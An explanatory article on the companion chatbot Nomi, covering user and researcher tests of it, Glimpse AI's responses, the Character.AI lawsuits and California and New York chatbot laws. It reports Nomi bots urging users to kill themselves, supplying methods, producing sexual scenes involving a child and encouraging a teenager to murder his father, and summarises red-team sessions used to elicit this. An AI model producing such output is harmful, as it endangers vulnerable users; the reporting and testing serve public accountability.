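# Nomi in the debate over companion chatbot regulation

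## What did Nomi's chatbots say, and how did Glimpse AI respond?

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to meet a user's social needs through a humanlike relationship that continues over many conversations. Users name the character, choose its role (such as girlfriend, parent or therapist) and adjust its personality and interests. The software remembers earlier chats, so users seem to be talking to the same character each day. By early 2025 more than 100 of these services existed, and journalists had reported several cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or violence.

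Nomi is one of the smaller services. Its maker, Glimpse AI, is a self-funded American company led by its founder and chief executive, Alex Cardinell. Seven people worked there in September 2025, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, put Nomi's downloads at 120,000. Character.AI, then the most popular companion platform, had 51 million. It was bankrupt by October 2026, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Nomi's users spent an average of 41 minutes a day with their bots, and on Reddit and Discord they praised the conversations for being unfiltered.

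Glimpse AI sells Nomi as "an AI companion with memory and a soul", and its stated policy is that AI must "remain unfiltered and uncensored" to live up to its potential. *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025) quoted that pledge alongside the terms of service, which cap the company's liability for AI-related harm at US$100. The company also calls Nomi an adults-only app, but Google Play rated it for ages 12 and up when Ciriello wrote, and an older Apple listing rated it 17+.

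### Three tests

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota, performs dramatic readings of his chats with language models and likes to push them into absurd situations to see where they stop. He had spent five months with a Nomi girlfriend called "Erin", whose personality he had customised. In late January 2025 he told the bot that a rival in a love triangle had shot it dead, and then that he could still hear its voice from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, the bot replied approvingly, and it continued to do so after he said this would mean killing himself. It also described methods and, when he asked for encouragement to steady his nerve, gave it directly.

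Nowatzki had no intention of harming himself, but he worried about users who might. He posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord server, where a volunteer moderator took them down and suggested he file a support ticket. In the ticket, he asked for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a message on each response pointing to 988, the US crisis line. A support specialist answered that the company did not "want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", though it cared about suicide awareness. Nowatzki wrote back that bots have no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. He received no reply and was banned from the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

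He suspected that the ridiculous story or Erin's custom personality might have caused the result. So in early February he created a second girlfriend, "Crystal", with default settings, and this time he talked about despair and suicidal thoughts. By his account the bot recommended methods "within six prompts". He had switched on a new feature that lets a Nomi message its user unprompted, and the next day he found two messages. In the first, the bot expressed full support for his decision and told him to kill himself. In the second, sent some hours later, it praised his courage and urged him not to second-guess himself.

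The company did not reply when Guo asked about those messages and the feature that had sent them. Cardinell did not answer her detailed questions either, including whether Nomi lets its chatbots discuss suicide and whether it had any guardrails. An unnamed representative sent a general statement. The representative wrote that simple word blocks and blind refusals of sensitive topics "have severe consequences of their own", so the company instead kept teaching its AI to listen and to care about the user. The representative added that "malicious users" might still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts".

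Two months later Raffaele Ciriello, who researches AI companions at the University of Sydney, published a harsher test in The Conversation. He ran it after a member of the public emailed him records of Nomi output far more harmful than earlier reports had described. He signed up with a false birth date and a throwaway email address, created a character he described in sexual terms as a 16-year-old girl, set the chat to explicit role-play, and posed as a 45-year-old man. In under 90 minutes on the free tier, the bot agreed to lower the character's age to eight and produced scenes of sexual violence and advice on abusing a child. When Ciriello feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him to kill himself and gave instructions. When he wrote that he wanted to kill others too, it suggested ways to do so, and it went on to call for violence against minorities.

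Glimpse AI replied with its main defence, that any major language model, whether from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, "can be easily jailbroken". A jailbreak is a prompt or scenario designed to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The company said that if someone had coerced a Nomi into writing harmful content, that did not reflect the model's "intended or typical behavior". It also said that the reporter had refused its request for evidence, and concluded from this that Ciriello had acted in bad faith.

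The Conversation responded in an editor's note that it had given the company a detailed summary of the session but withheld the full transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability. The concern about liability is easy to believe, since the session included sexual material about a child. But a developer trying to reproduce a fault would want the exact prompts, and readers cannot judge from a summary how hard Ciriello had to push the chatbot.

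In August the Australian radio programme triple j hack covered Ciriello's findings. *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025) quoted a statement Cardinell gave the programme. Cardinell wrote that the reports were "likely outdated" because a core update had addressed "many of the malicious attack vectors". He added that several users had told the company directly that Nomi had saved their lives.

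The following month the same programme, from Australia's public broadcaster ABC, carried a third test. Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from Victoria, filmed his own session. He gave the bot an interest in violence and knives, then posed as a 15-year-old to test whether Nomi had any safeguards for minors, according to a summary of the ABC's report by the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. He wrote that he sometimes hated his father. The bot encouraged him to murder his father, gave graphic instructions, urged him to film the killing and engaged in sexual role-play, according to the AI Incident Database's *Samuel McCarthy* entry. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, had seen the whole transcript when he discussed the case in RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025).

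### Does "jailbreak" describe what the testers did?

The word fits only if the developer meant the model to refuse and the user designed a way around the refusal.

Glimpse AI has not made clear what it meant its model to refuse. It told The Conversation that harmful output was unintended, but it also advertised an uncensored product and left Guo's question about suicide unanswered. When eSafety wrote to the company in October 2025, Nomi's terms of service still did not specifically prohibit using the service to generate instruction in suicide or self-harm. This doesn't prove that the model had no such limits, because terms of service bind users and reveal little about how a company trains its model. But without a specific prohibition, it is difficult for anyone outside the company to check its claim that harmful output was unintended.

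Whether the testers designed a way around a refusal depends on the session. The defence has some support in Erin's case, because Nowatzki had built a preposterous fiction over months and language models tend to continue the story they are given. He himself called the bot a "'yes-and' machine". But he also stated plainly that he was talking about killing himself, whereas a jailbreaker normally hides the request.

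Crystal's session is much harder for the company to explain, because it involved no love triangle, afterlife or custom personality. Nowatzki wrote that he was in despair and thinking about suicide, which is roughly what a suicidal user would write. Crisis protocols exist for this case. They detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a helpline or similar service. California (2025) has since legally required operators, the companies that make companion chatbots available to its residents, to have such a protocol. If six despairing prompts on default settings count as an attack, so does any conversation in which a user turns to a Nomi in a crisis. The two follow-up messages are even harder to defend, because Nowatzki was not typing anything when they arrived, although the previous day's chat was presumably still in the bot's memory.

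The Crystal conversation was a single test by a man who was looking for problems. The count of six prompts is his own, and six prompts leave room for some steering. His was not the first complaint, though. Guo found that several users had raised their bots' talk of suicide on the Discord server, going back to November 2023, when one described a Nomi that had joined a suicide pact "all in" and then backed away when pressed. None of this shows how often Nomi's chatbots talk this way, and the company's word "typical" could be correct in the sense that most chats never touch on suicide.

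Ciriello's session looks the most like an attack, because he wrote a character made for abuse and kept escalating. But Glimpse AI offered role-play and explicit chat as options, and checking the character's description could have stopped the test at the first step. Glimpse AI later told eSafety that it blocked keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating characters that present as minors. Either the company added this block after Ciriello's test, or the block missed a plain statement that the character was 16. Ciriello's exchange about suicide is weaker evidence than Nowatzki's second run, because Ciriello's chat was already deep in violent role-play by then.

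McCarthy gave the bot an interest in violence, which probably explains much of the violence in its replies, and a second run without that interest would have helped. But it cannot explain why the bot disregarded his age. An adults-only service has a reason to end the conversation when a user says he is 15, whatever interests the character has been given.

The broader claim, that every major model can be jailbroken, is true, but a user's safety depends on how much work that takes. The company offered no evidence on this, and its critics offered little more. Ciriello wrote that even Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, have some filters, while Nomi's instructions were explicit and inciting. But he didn't report running the same prompts on a rival, so his suggestion that Nomi might be the worst of the bunch is unconfirmed. Even without a ranking, it is bad that a default Nomi went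 wrong in six prompts.

The censorship argument is in tension with the jailbreak defence, since a company that objects to filters on principle has less standing to complain when someone gets past them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails. The company does have a point about crude word blocks, because someone who confides a suicidal thought and receives a canned refusal may well stop confiding. But Nowatzki had also made a smaller request, for a helpline number attached to the reply, which would remove nothing from it. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, pointed out that search engines and social networks already show such messages. The support specialist's answer about "language and thoughts" did not address this request.

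Some users credit Nomi with saving their lives, and there is no good reason to think they are lying. Guo also wrote that many people have had positive or at least harmless experiences with companion apps. But a service can help some people and endanger others, and the company gave no figures for comparing the two groups.

### Safeguards since the tests

Cardinell's August statement promised fixes for "many" faults, so some could remain. If McCarthy recorded his session close to 20 September 2025, the date in the AI Incident Database, the update had left serious faults unfixed.

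The fullest account of Nomi's safeguards comes from the company's answers to eSafety, which the regulator did not test. The answers cover July to September 2025, some six months after Nowatzki's support ticket. Nomi still did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts, and none of the company's seven staff worked solely on trust and safety. The company red-teamed only some of the models it used, meaning it deliberately tested them for harmful or unsafe behaviour. It reported holding back models that failed the self-harm checks. Its position on distress had barely changed since February. It told the regulator that a well-trained language model learns to recognise a distressed user and respond with empathy, so it treated detection as part of the model's training.

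That leaves Nomi relying mostly on the model's own judgement. Cardinell told Digital Trends that Nomi ran on an in-house model trained on the company's own data. Glimpse AI's answers to eSafety indicate that this meant fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and that the company did none of the initial training. The company therefore chose how its characters would respond to despair, even if others had built the underlying model. When Crystal's training failed, no separate check caught the output.

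After September 2025, Glimpse AI added what it described as a hidden, always-present and expanded instruction to every Nomi, telling it to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. By March 2026, the company had also committed to more age assurance (verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age), according to eSafety. The hidden instruction is a significant change for a company that had called for AI without filters. But the model may not follow it, whereas the helpline message Nowatzki asked for could appear regardless of what the model wrote.

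## How does Nomi's record compare with the lawsuits against Character.AI?

Nomi produced its worst output for adults who were testing it, and none of them reported an injury. The families who sued Character.AI described children who had used the app in earnest and been seriously harmed. Critics compared the two apps in the first press reports on Nomi, mostly to argue that Nomi was worse.

### What the families alleged

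Megan Garcia, a lawyer and mother from Florida, sued in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), her order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge has to treat a plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the order does not establish that they are true.

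Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, aged 14, and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character Daenerys what she would say if he could come home right now. The bot urged him to, and moments later he took his own life. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) said that he had previously confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, that it never told him to talk to a human, and that the platform had no means of alerting an adult.

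Garcia sued on the theory that the app was a badly designed product. The company gave its characters human mannerisms, did not check users' ages and offered no way to report harmful chats. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

Two Texas families sued the same defendants in December 2024, one over an 11-year-old girl and the other over J.F., a 17-year-old boy with autism. When J.F. complained to a bot about his screen-time limits, it replied that it was sometimes unsurprised by news of children killing their parents after years of abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR story on the case. In another exchange, a bot described self-harm as feeling good. J.F.'s mother, A.F., told the same Senate hearing that her son had lost 20 pounds, cut his arm in front of the family and become violent towards her (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). By then he was living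 in a residential treatment centre. In their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the families asked the court to take the app offline until the company had fixed it.

Character.AI would not discuss the suit with NPR, but it said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive content less likely. It also tried to keep A.F.'s claims out of court. By her account, it relied on a contract, supposedly accepted by J.F. at 15, that sent disputes to arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Nomi's terms set the same cap.

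### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its chatbots produce speech and users have a right to receive it. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media posts, both of which American courts protect.

In May 2025 Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Resembling video games was not enough. She wanted to know whether the output expresses anything, and she drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt that a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool does the choosing. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

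Both sides have misdescribed this ruling, or come close to doing so. Tech Justice Law, the organisation that Meetali Jain leads, says on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that Judge Conway concluded chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but she left the question open. The free-speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which is harsh given that she wrote several pages of reasoning, though she didn't settle the matter.

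Her second holding matters more for Nomi. She treated the app as a product, so Garcia could pursue product-liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let nearly all the other claims proceed.

No trial followed. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) lists the Texas suit among those being settled. The filings did not disclose any terms. The Garcia case was finally dismissed on 15 October and the Texas case on 21 October, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), an app maker's survey of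 court dockets. Both dismissals were "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy on 12 October and put itself up for sale, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

Moen points out that no court has yet found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The families' accounts remain allegations, and the settlements don't show whether they are true.

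### Was Nomi worse?

Jain, Garcia's co-counsel, contrasted Nowatzki's screenshots with Character.AI's argument that "suicide was not mentioned" in Sewell's final conversation. She told Guo that this argument "flies in the face of how humans talk", since people can mean suicide without using the word. The screenshots show the Nomi bot discussing suicide by name and supplying methods and instructions, which Jain found "really incredible".

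She is right that Glimpse AI could never claim its bot had been misunderstood. But she compares Nomi's most explicit messages with the last few lines of a ten-month relationship. Garcia's complaint also cited earlier remarks that Character.AI's bots made about suicide, and Tech Justice Law says the system repeatedly steered Sewell back to the subject. Explicit wording is also a poor measure of danger. By Garcia's account, an invitation to come home was enough to lead a boy who thought he was in love to kill himself, whereas Nowatzki read far blunter messages and took them to a journalist.

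The wording does matter for prevention. Even a crude filter should catch a message that tells a user to kill himself, but it would probably let the "come home" exchange through, so Character.AI would have needed to act on what Sewell had disclosed earlier.

In The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025), Ciriello ranked Nomi below Character.AI and Replika because those two had at least some filters. This was true of Character.AI by the time he wrote. After Garcia sued, the company added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when self-harm comes up, Michigan Public reported. Nowatzki had asked Glimpse AI for something similar and did not get it. The Texas families' lawyers nevertheless called Character.AI's improvements "illusory and ineffective".

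Ciriello's two examples of real-world harm are Sewell's death and the case of Jaswant Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to assassinate the Queen, after planning the attack with a Replika chatbot. These examples fit poorly with his ranking, because both Sewell and Chail had used services that he credited with filters. Either the filters were added later or they did not work.

J.F.'s case and McCarthy's test match most closely, because in both a chatbot responded to a teenager's complaint about a parent with talk of killing. Nomi's text was plainly worse, since its bot gave instructions while J.F.'s expressed sympathy. But McCarthy was an adult posing as a teenager, he had given his bot an interest in violence, and his father was in no danger, whereas J.F.'s mother, A.F., told senators that she had become afraid of her own child.

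### Scale and audience

Character.AI had 51 million downloads in February 2025, 425 times Nomi's 120,000. This gap alone could explain why all the known plaintiffs sued Character.AI rather than Nomi. By January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendants had agreed to settle five suits. At the same rate per download, about 0.01 suits would be expected against Nomi. The wider settlement covered "numerous claimants", according to a filing that Moen cites, but even if there were a hundred, the expected number at Nomi would be only about 0.25.

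Downloads are a rough measure, since many people install an app and never open it again, but most of the other known differences also give reason to expect fewer injuries at Nomi. Character.AI openly admitted teenagers, and its users averaged more than two hours a day on it, according to press reports that Garcia cited. Nomi's users averaged 41 minutes. Glimpse AI calls Nomi adults-only, which probably means it attracts fewer children, although a false birth date was enough to get in. One would therefore expect no known injuries at Nomi even if it were several times more dangerous per user than Character.AI.

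Nobody appears to have sued Glimpse AI. Moen's overview of the litigation covers two chatbot makers, Character.AI and OpenAI. Neither Guo nor Ciriello named anyone whom Nomi had injured. Before Nowatzki, other users had complained on Discord about their bots' talk of suicide, but in Guo's account they did not report any injury either. A claim could still exist out of public view, since arbitration is usually private and a company can settle before anyone files.

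### What can tests and lawsuits prove?

To win damages, a plaintiff has to show that the product caused an actual injury. Causation would have been the hardest part of Garcia's case. She attributed her son's diagnosed mental-health problems to the app, but a defence lawyer could have attributed them to something else. Google denied any role in his death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Because the case settled, no jury weighed the full chat logs and medical evidence that a trial would have brought out.

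Nowatzki, Ciriello and McCarthy had no injury to sue over, but their tests could help someone who did. In the Texas complaint, the lawyers offered tests of Character.AI's own bots as proof that the company consistently failed to follow its terms of service. Tests can also show that a company knew of a danger. Conway let the negligence claim proceed partly because, on the facts alleged, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. After Nowatzki's support ticket, Glimpse AI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk from Nomi.

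In such a case, Glimpse AI would presumably raise a First Amendment defence, since its stated policy describes Nomi as "built on freedom of expression". Under Conway's reasoning, a plaintiff might have a stronger claim over Nomi's design than over the shocking transcripts. The claim could target, for example, the feature that sent Crystal's unprompted messages or the sign-up page that accepted Ciriello's false birth date. However, Conway is one trial judge interpreting Florida law, and other courts need not follow her.

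A test also shows only how an app behaved when it was tested. In October 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reported on a suit by Kentucky's attorney general over conversations from 2025. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, but Character.AI had added safeguards since those conversations, so this result is weak evidence of how its chatbots behaved in 2025. Likewise, the Nomi tests of 2025 cannot establish how the app behaves today.

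It takes much less evidence to justify requiring a crisis protocol than to support a claim for damages. A lawmaker only has to believe that suicidal people will use these services, that a bot can respond dangerously, and that a referral to a helpline costs little. Nowatzki's default-settings test is good evidence that a bot can respond dangerously. Nobody knows how often this happens, but that matters little because an inexpensive safeguard is worth having even against a rare failure. Garcia's account adds the case of a real user, her son, who disclosed suicidal thoughts and, according to her, got no referral.

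Banning minors from companion chatbots is a much bigger step, and neither the lawsuits nor the Nomi tests are enough to justify it. A ban would take the service away from every young user, including any it helps, so the case for it depends on how common serious harm is and whether milder rules would prevent it. Lawsuits come from the worst outcomes and leave out the teenagers who were fine. The Nomi tests are even weaker evidence of how common harm is, since no child took part. McCarthy's test is better evidence for age assurance than for a ban, since Nomi already claims to exclude children.

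The two mothers did not ask the Senate for a ban either. Garcia wanted Congress to prohibit "romantic or sensual" outputs to children and to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols. A.F. asked for independent certification of AI tools before release and for families to have the right to take companies to court in public.

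## How much did Nomi matter to lawmakers in California, New York and Washington?

Nomi played a small part in California's legislation. The state's companion chatbot law covers the app, but the law's author and his main witness based their arguments on cases involving other chatbots, mostly Character.AI. Nomi entered the debate indirectly, through product tests that an advocacy group used to promote a second bill, which the governor vetoed.

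### What SB 243 requires

California state senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. Guo's article on Nowatzki's chats came out a week later, so the bill can't have begun as a response to Nomi. Legislators could still have responded to the case afterwards, since they rewrote the bill heavily before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

The early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging heavier use, according to *Companion chatbots* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for an April hearing. Operators would also have had to remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human, adopt a crisis protocol and submit to regular third-party audits.

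The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) shows that the Assembly removed much of this, including the audits and the limits on rewards and engagement. It kept the three-hourly reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Operators must give other users a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. For known minors, operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

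From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law also includes a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The crisis protocol, however, became stricter. The April version of the bill required it to address suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. Under the final law, it must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. This addition fits Nowatzki's complaint well, since he objected to what his Nomi chatbot had told him to do. But Sewell Setzer's case could also have prompted the change, and the floor analysis does not link the change to Nomi.

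The Assembly passed the final version 59–1. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch were listed as supporters in July but no longer were by the time of the vote.

### The cases legislators heard

For the April hearing, committee staff quoted Sewell's chats at length and retold J.F.'s story. They also quoted an August 2024 MIT Technology Review essay on addictive chatbots, but not Guo's article in the same magazine.

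By July the staff had more examples. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described a Belgian man who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and ChatGPT users who had developed delusions. It also described an experiment in which a chatbot urged Pedro, a recovering addict invented by the researchers, to take methamphetamine. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) repeated several of these examples. None of these analyses mentions Nomi, and neither does the final floor analysis.

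The Pedro example shows that staff were willing to use a test with no real victim. They also discussed two lesser-known apps, EVA AI and Romantic AI, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis of the second bill, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). They may not have come across Nowatzki's story, or they may have thought the Character.AI cases made the point well enough.

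Those cases had more force at the hearing. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) is a transcript of the 8 July hearing, where Padilla cited Sewell's death and a chatbot that had encouraged a minor to attack his parents. Garcia then testified that her son might still be alive if a law had required suicide protocols. Josh Lowenthal, who was chairing, told her "your advocacy works" and asked to coauthor the bill. Nobody mentioned Nomi in the discussion.

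Nowatzki's screenshots would have helped Padilla because Glimpse AI did not deny that its bot had written the messages, whereas Character.AI denied responsibility for Sewell's death. But Nowatzki, a podcaster who was never in danger, would have been a far less persuasive witness than Sewell's bereaved mother.

In late August, Padilla (2025) cited "Adam's story" alongside Sewell's in *Letter to Colleague SB 243*. News had broken a day earlier that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI over his suicide. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla published a statement from Garcia that a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide". This overstates the law, which requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing such content but can't ensure that the protocol always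 works.

### Common Sense Media's tests and AB 1064

Nomi's clearest connection to the legislature began on 30 April 2025, when Common Sense Media published its risk assessments of companion apps. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among the products tested, and The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* also lists Snapchat.

Testers tried to get past the age restrictions and get the bots to give harmful replies. The group then rated the products against its own principles, which include safety, fairness and trustworthiness. Experts from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which studies technology and mental health, advised on the work. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI credits two of them, Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic, with "input and guidance".

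The testers got around the age gates easily. The bots engaged in sexual role-play, produced racial stereotypes, suggested that users harm themselves or others, and claimed to be real and conscious. Common Sense Media rated the whole category "Unacceptable" for under-18s and called for age assurance stronger than asking users how old they are.

These findings are hard to apply to Nomi because the group's announcement pools the results. Djordjevic told The Markup that one bot had been willing to role-play sex between an adult and a minor, but the article does not name the bot. The announcement also gives no figures for how often the bots misbehaved. Nowatzki's two conversations are therefore more informative about Nomi, even though Common Sense Media's project was larger and had expert help.

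Cardinell told The Markup that Nomi was not for under-18s and that the company supported age restrictions that kept users anonymous. He condemned "inappropriate usage" and said the company was continuously strengthening Nomi's defences against misuse. Neither he nor Character.AI's spokesperson addressed the findings.

Common Sense Media had an interest in the result because it was already seeking a restriction that the assessment would support. It was sponsoring AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 20 February, according to Contra Costa News' *Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025). By mid-April, the bill would have barred children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful attachment or manipulate them into harmful behaviour. Stanford's involvement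 is some reassurance, but it doesn't make the assessment neutral.

AB 1064 also shrank. It originally proposed a nine-member standards board, risk ratings for AI products used by children, audits and consumer labels. Amendments reduced it to a ban on operators offering under-18s companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

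Common Sense Media promoted the slimmer bill with a fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, which listed the group's "Risk Assessment for character.AI, Replika, and Nomi" under "Recommended resources for legislative staff". The group also cited its own testing as evidence that the bots easily produce sexual content and dangerous advice. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a web page about the bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, also referred readers to the group's report on AI companions.

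So the evidence for a California bill did include Nomi, as one of several products in a pooled test. For harm to real children, the fact sheet linked to news stories about Raine and Sewell. The group's April op-ed in Tech Policy Press, *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends*, had argued the same way, citing the Florida and Texas cases before the tests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), a staff review of the bill from July, again relied on Sewell and J.F. and did not mention Nomi.

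Newsom vetoed AB 1064. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He was worried about general tools such as ChatGPT, which teenagers may need to learn to use. This concern hardly applies to Nomi, which claims not to admit minors.

### Objections to the bills

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, said it shared SB 243's aims but objected to the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. Its representative, Robert Boykin, told the July hearing that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could fall under it because they converse like humans and remember context. He asked whether a homework helper would count as meeting a "social need". Assembly staff replied that the term comes from psychology and refers to belonging, as in friendship or romance. They also argued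 that the bill should cover general chatbots because people become attached to them too, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

The staff had a point about ChatGPT, as the Raine lawsuit soon suggested. But this dispute hardly affects Nomi, which is a companion chatbot under any reasonable definition. TechNet considered "a realistic, character companion chatbot" riskier than general models, and the narrower law it was asking for would still have applied to Nomi.

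TechNet also warned that the private right of action would expose companies to lawsuits over trivial glitches, such as a late reminder. Assembly Judiciary staff answered that only someone with a concrete injury could sue. That answers most of the objection, but defending even a weak lawsuit could be expensive for a company with seven employees.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected on First Amendment grounds that the crisis protocol regulates speech based on its content, so the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but it considered the requirement vague because the protocol had to include, but not be "limited to", a referral.

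Padilla told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he had tried to tailor the language "very narrowly", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. Legislators dropped the limits on rewards and engagement, which EFF had also attacked, but kept the open-ended wording on protocols. EFF is right that an operator cannot tell from that wording how good a protocol has to be, but it is clear enough that a user who expresses suicidal thoughts must at least get a referral. Nomi was not providing these referrals in September 2025.

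The industry had a stronger constitutional argument against AB 1064, because that bill restricted what minors could use. *Floor Alert* (2025), from a coalition that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), compared the bill to an earlier California law that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Brown v. EMA*. Opponents also called the fears about teenagers' mental health a "moral panic" and cited a study in which a humanlike chatbot made children value reading more. Assembly staff replied that the bill targeted only chatbots that could foreseeably cause specific harms. A reading companion might well have been allowed under that standard, but its maker would have had to predict everything its language model could do, which is difficult.

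### The 2026 bills

Padilla followed up in January 2026 with SB 300. It would replace SB 243's requirement of "reasonable measures" against sexual content for minors with a duty to prevent such content outright, and extend the rule to "facilitating the exchange" of sexually explicit material. TechNet objected that nobody had yet seen how the original law worked in practice.

By this point, legislators were worried about much larger companies than Nomi. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) cited Meta's internal rules, which had allowed "sensual" chats with children, along with xAI's explicit companions and OpenAI's plans for erotica. Nomi would also have been a fitting example, since McCarthy had reported four months earlier that a Nomi bot engaged in sexual role-play after he said he was 15.

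A second 2026 bill, SB 1119, also builds on SB 243. It passed the Senate's privacy committee 7–0 and then the Judiciary Committee, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

### Nowatzki's conversation under California and New York law

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Like California's, it requires operators to have a crisis protocol. Operators must also tell all users, adults as well as minors, that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

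Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* listed New York among the states with companion chatbot bills in 2025, and Common Sense Media said in April of that year that it was supporting bills there. New York lawmakers may therefore have heard about the group's tests too, but its support alone doesn't show that the tests influenced the law.

Nowatzki lives in Minnesota, where neither law would have protected him. Suppose he had lived in California or New York and had his conversation with Crystal after both laws took effect.

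Both laws would have required a referral to a crisis service when he wrote that he was thinking about suicide. He had asked for something close to this in his support ticket, and the company could not have refused it as censorship. The duty depends on what a user writes, so it would have applied even though he was only testing. It would also have applied to his earlier chat with Erin, in which he wrote just as plainly about suicide.

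California's law would then have gone further than New York's. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing output like Crystal's recommendation of methods, whereas New York's law concentrates on detecting the user's distress and responding to it. California's requirement would also cover the two messages the bot sent the next day, since it applies to content the chatbot produces whether or not the user has just written something.

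However, the feature that sent those messages would remain legal. Assembly staff had given unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example of what an early version of SB 243 would restrict, but legislators removed that provision.

Notices that a chatbot is not human would have made little difference to Nowatzki. He knew he was talking to software, so California would probably not have required one. New York would have, but the notice would not have made Crystal's advice less dangerous.

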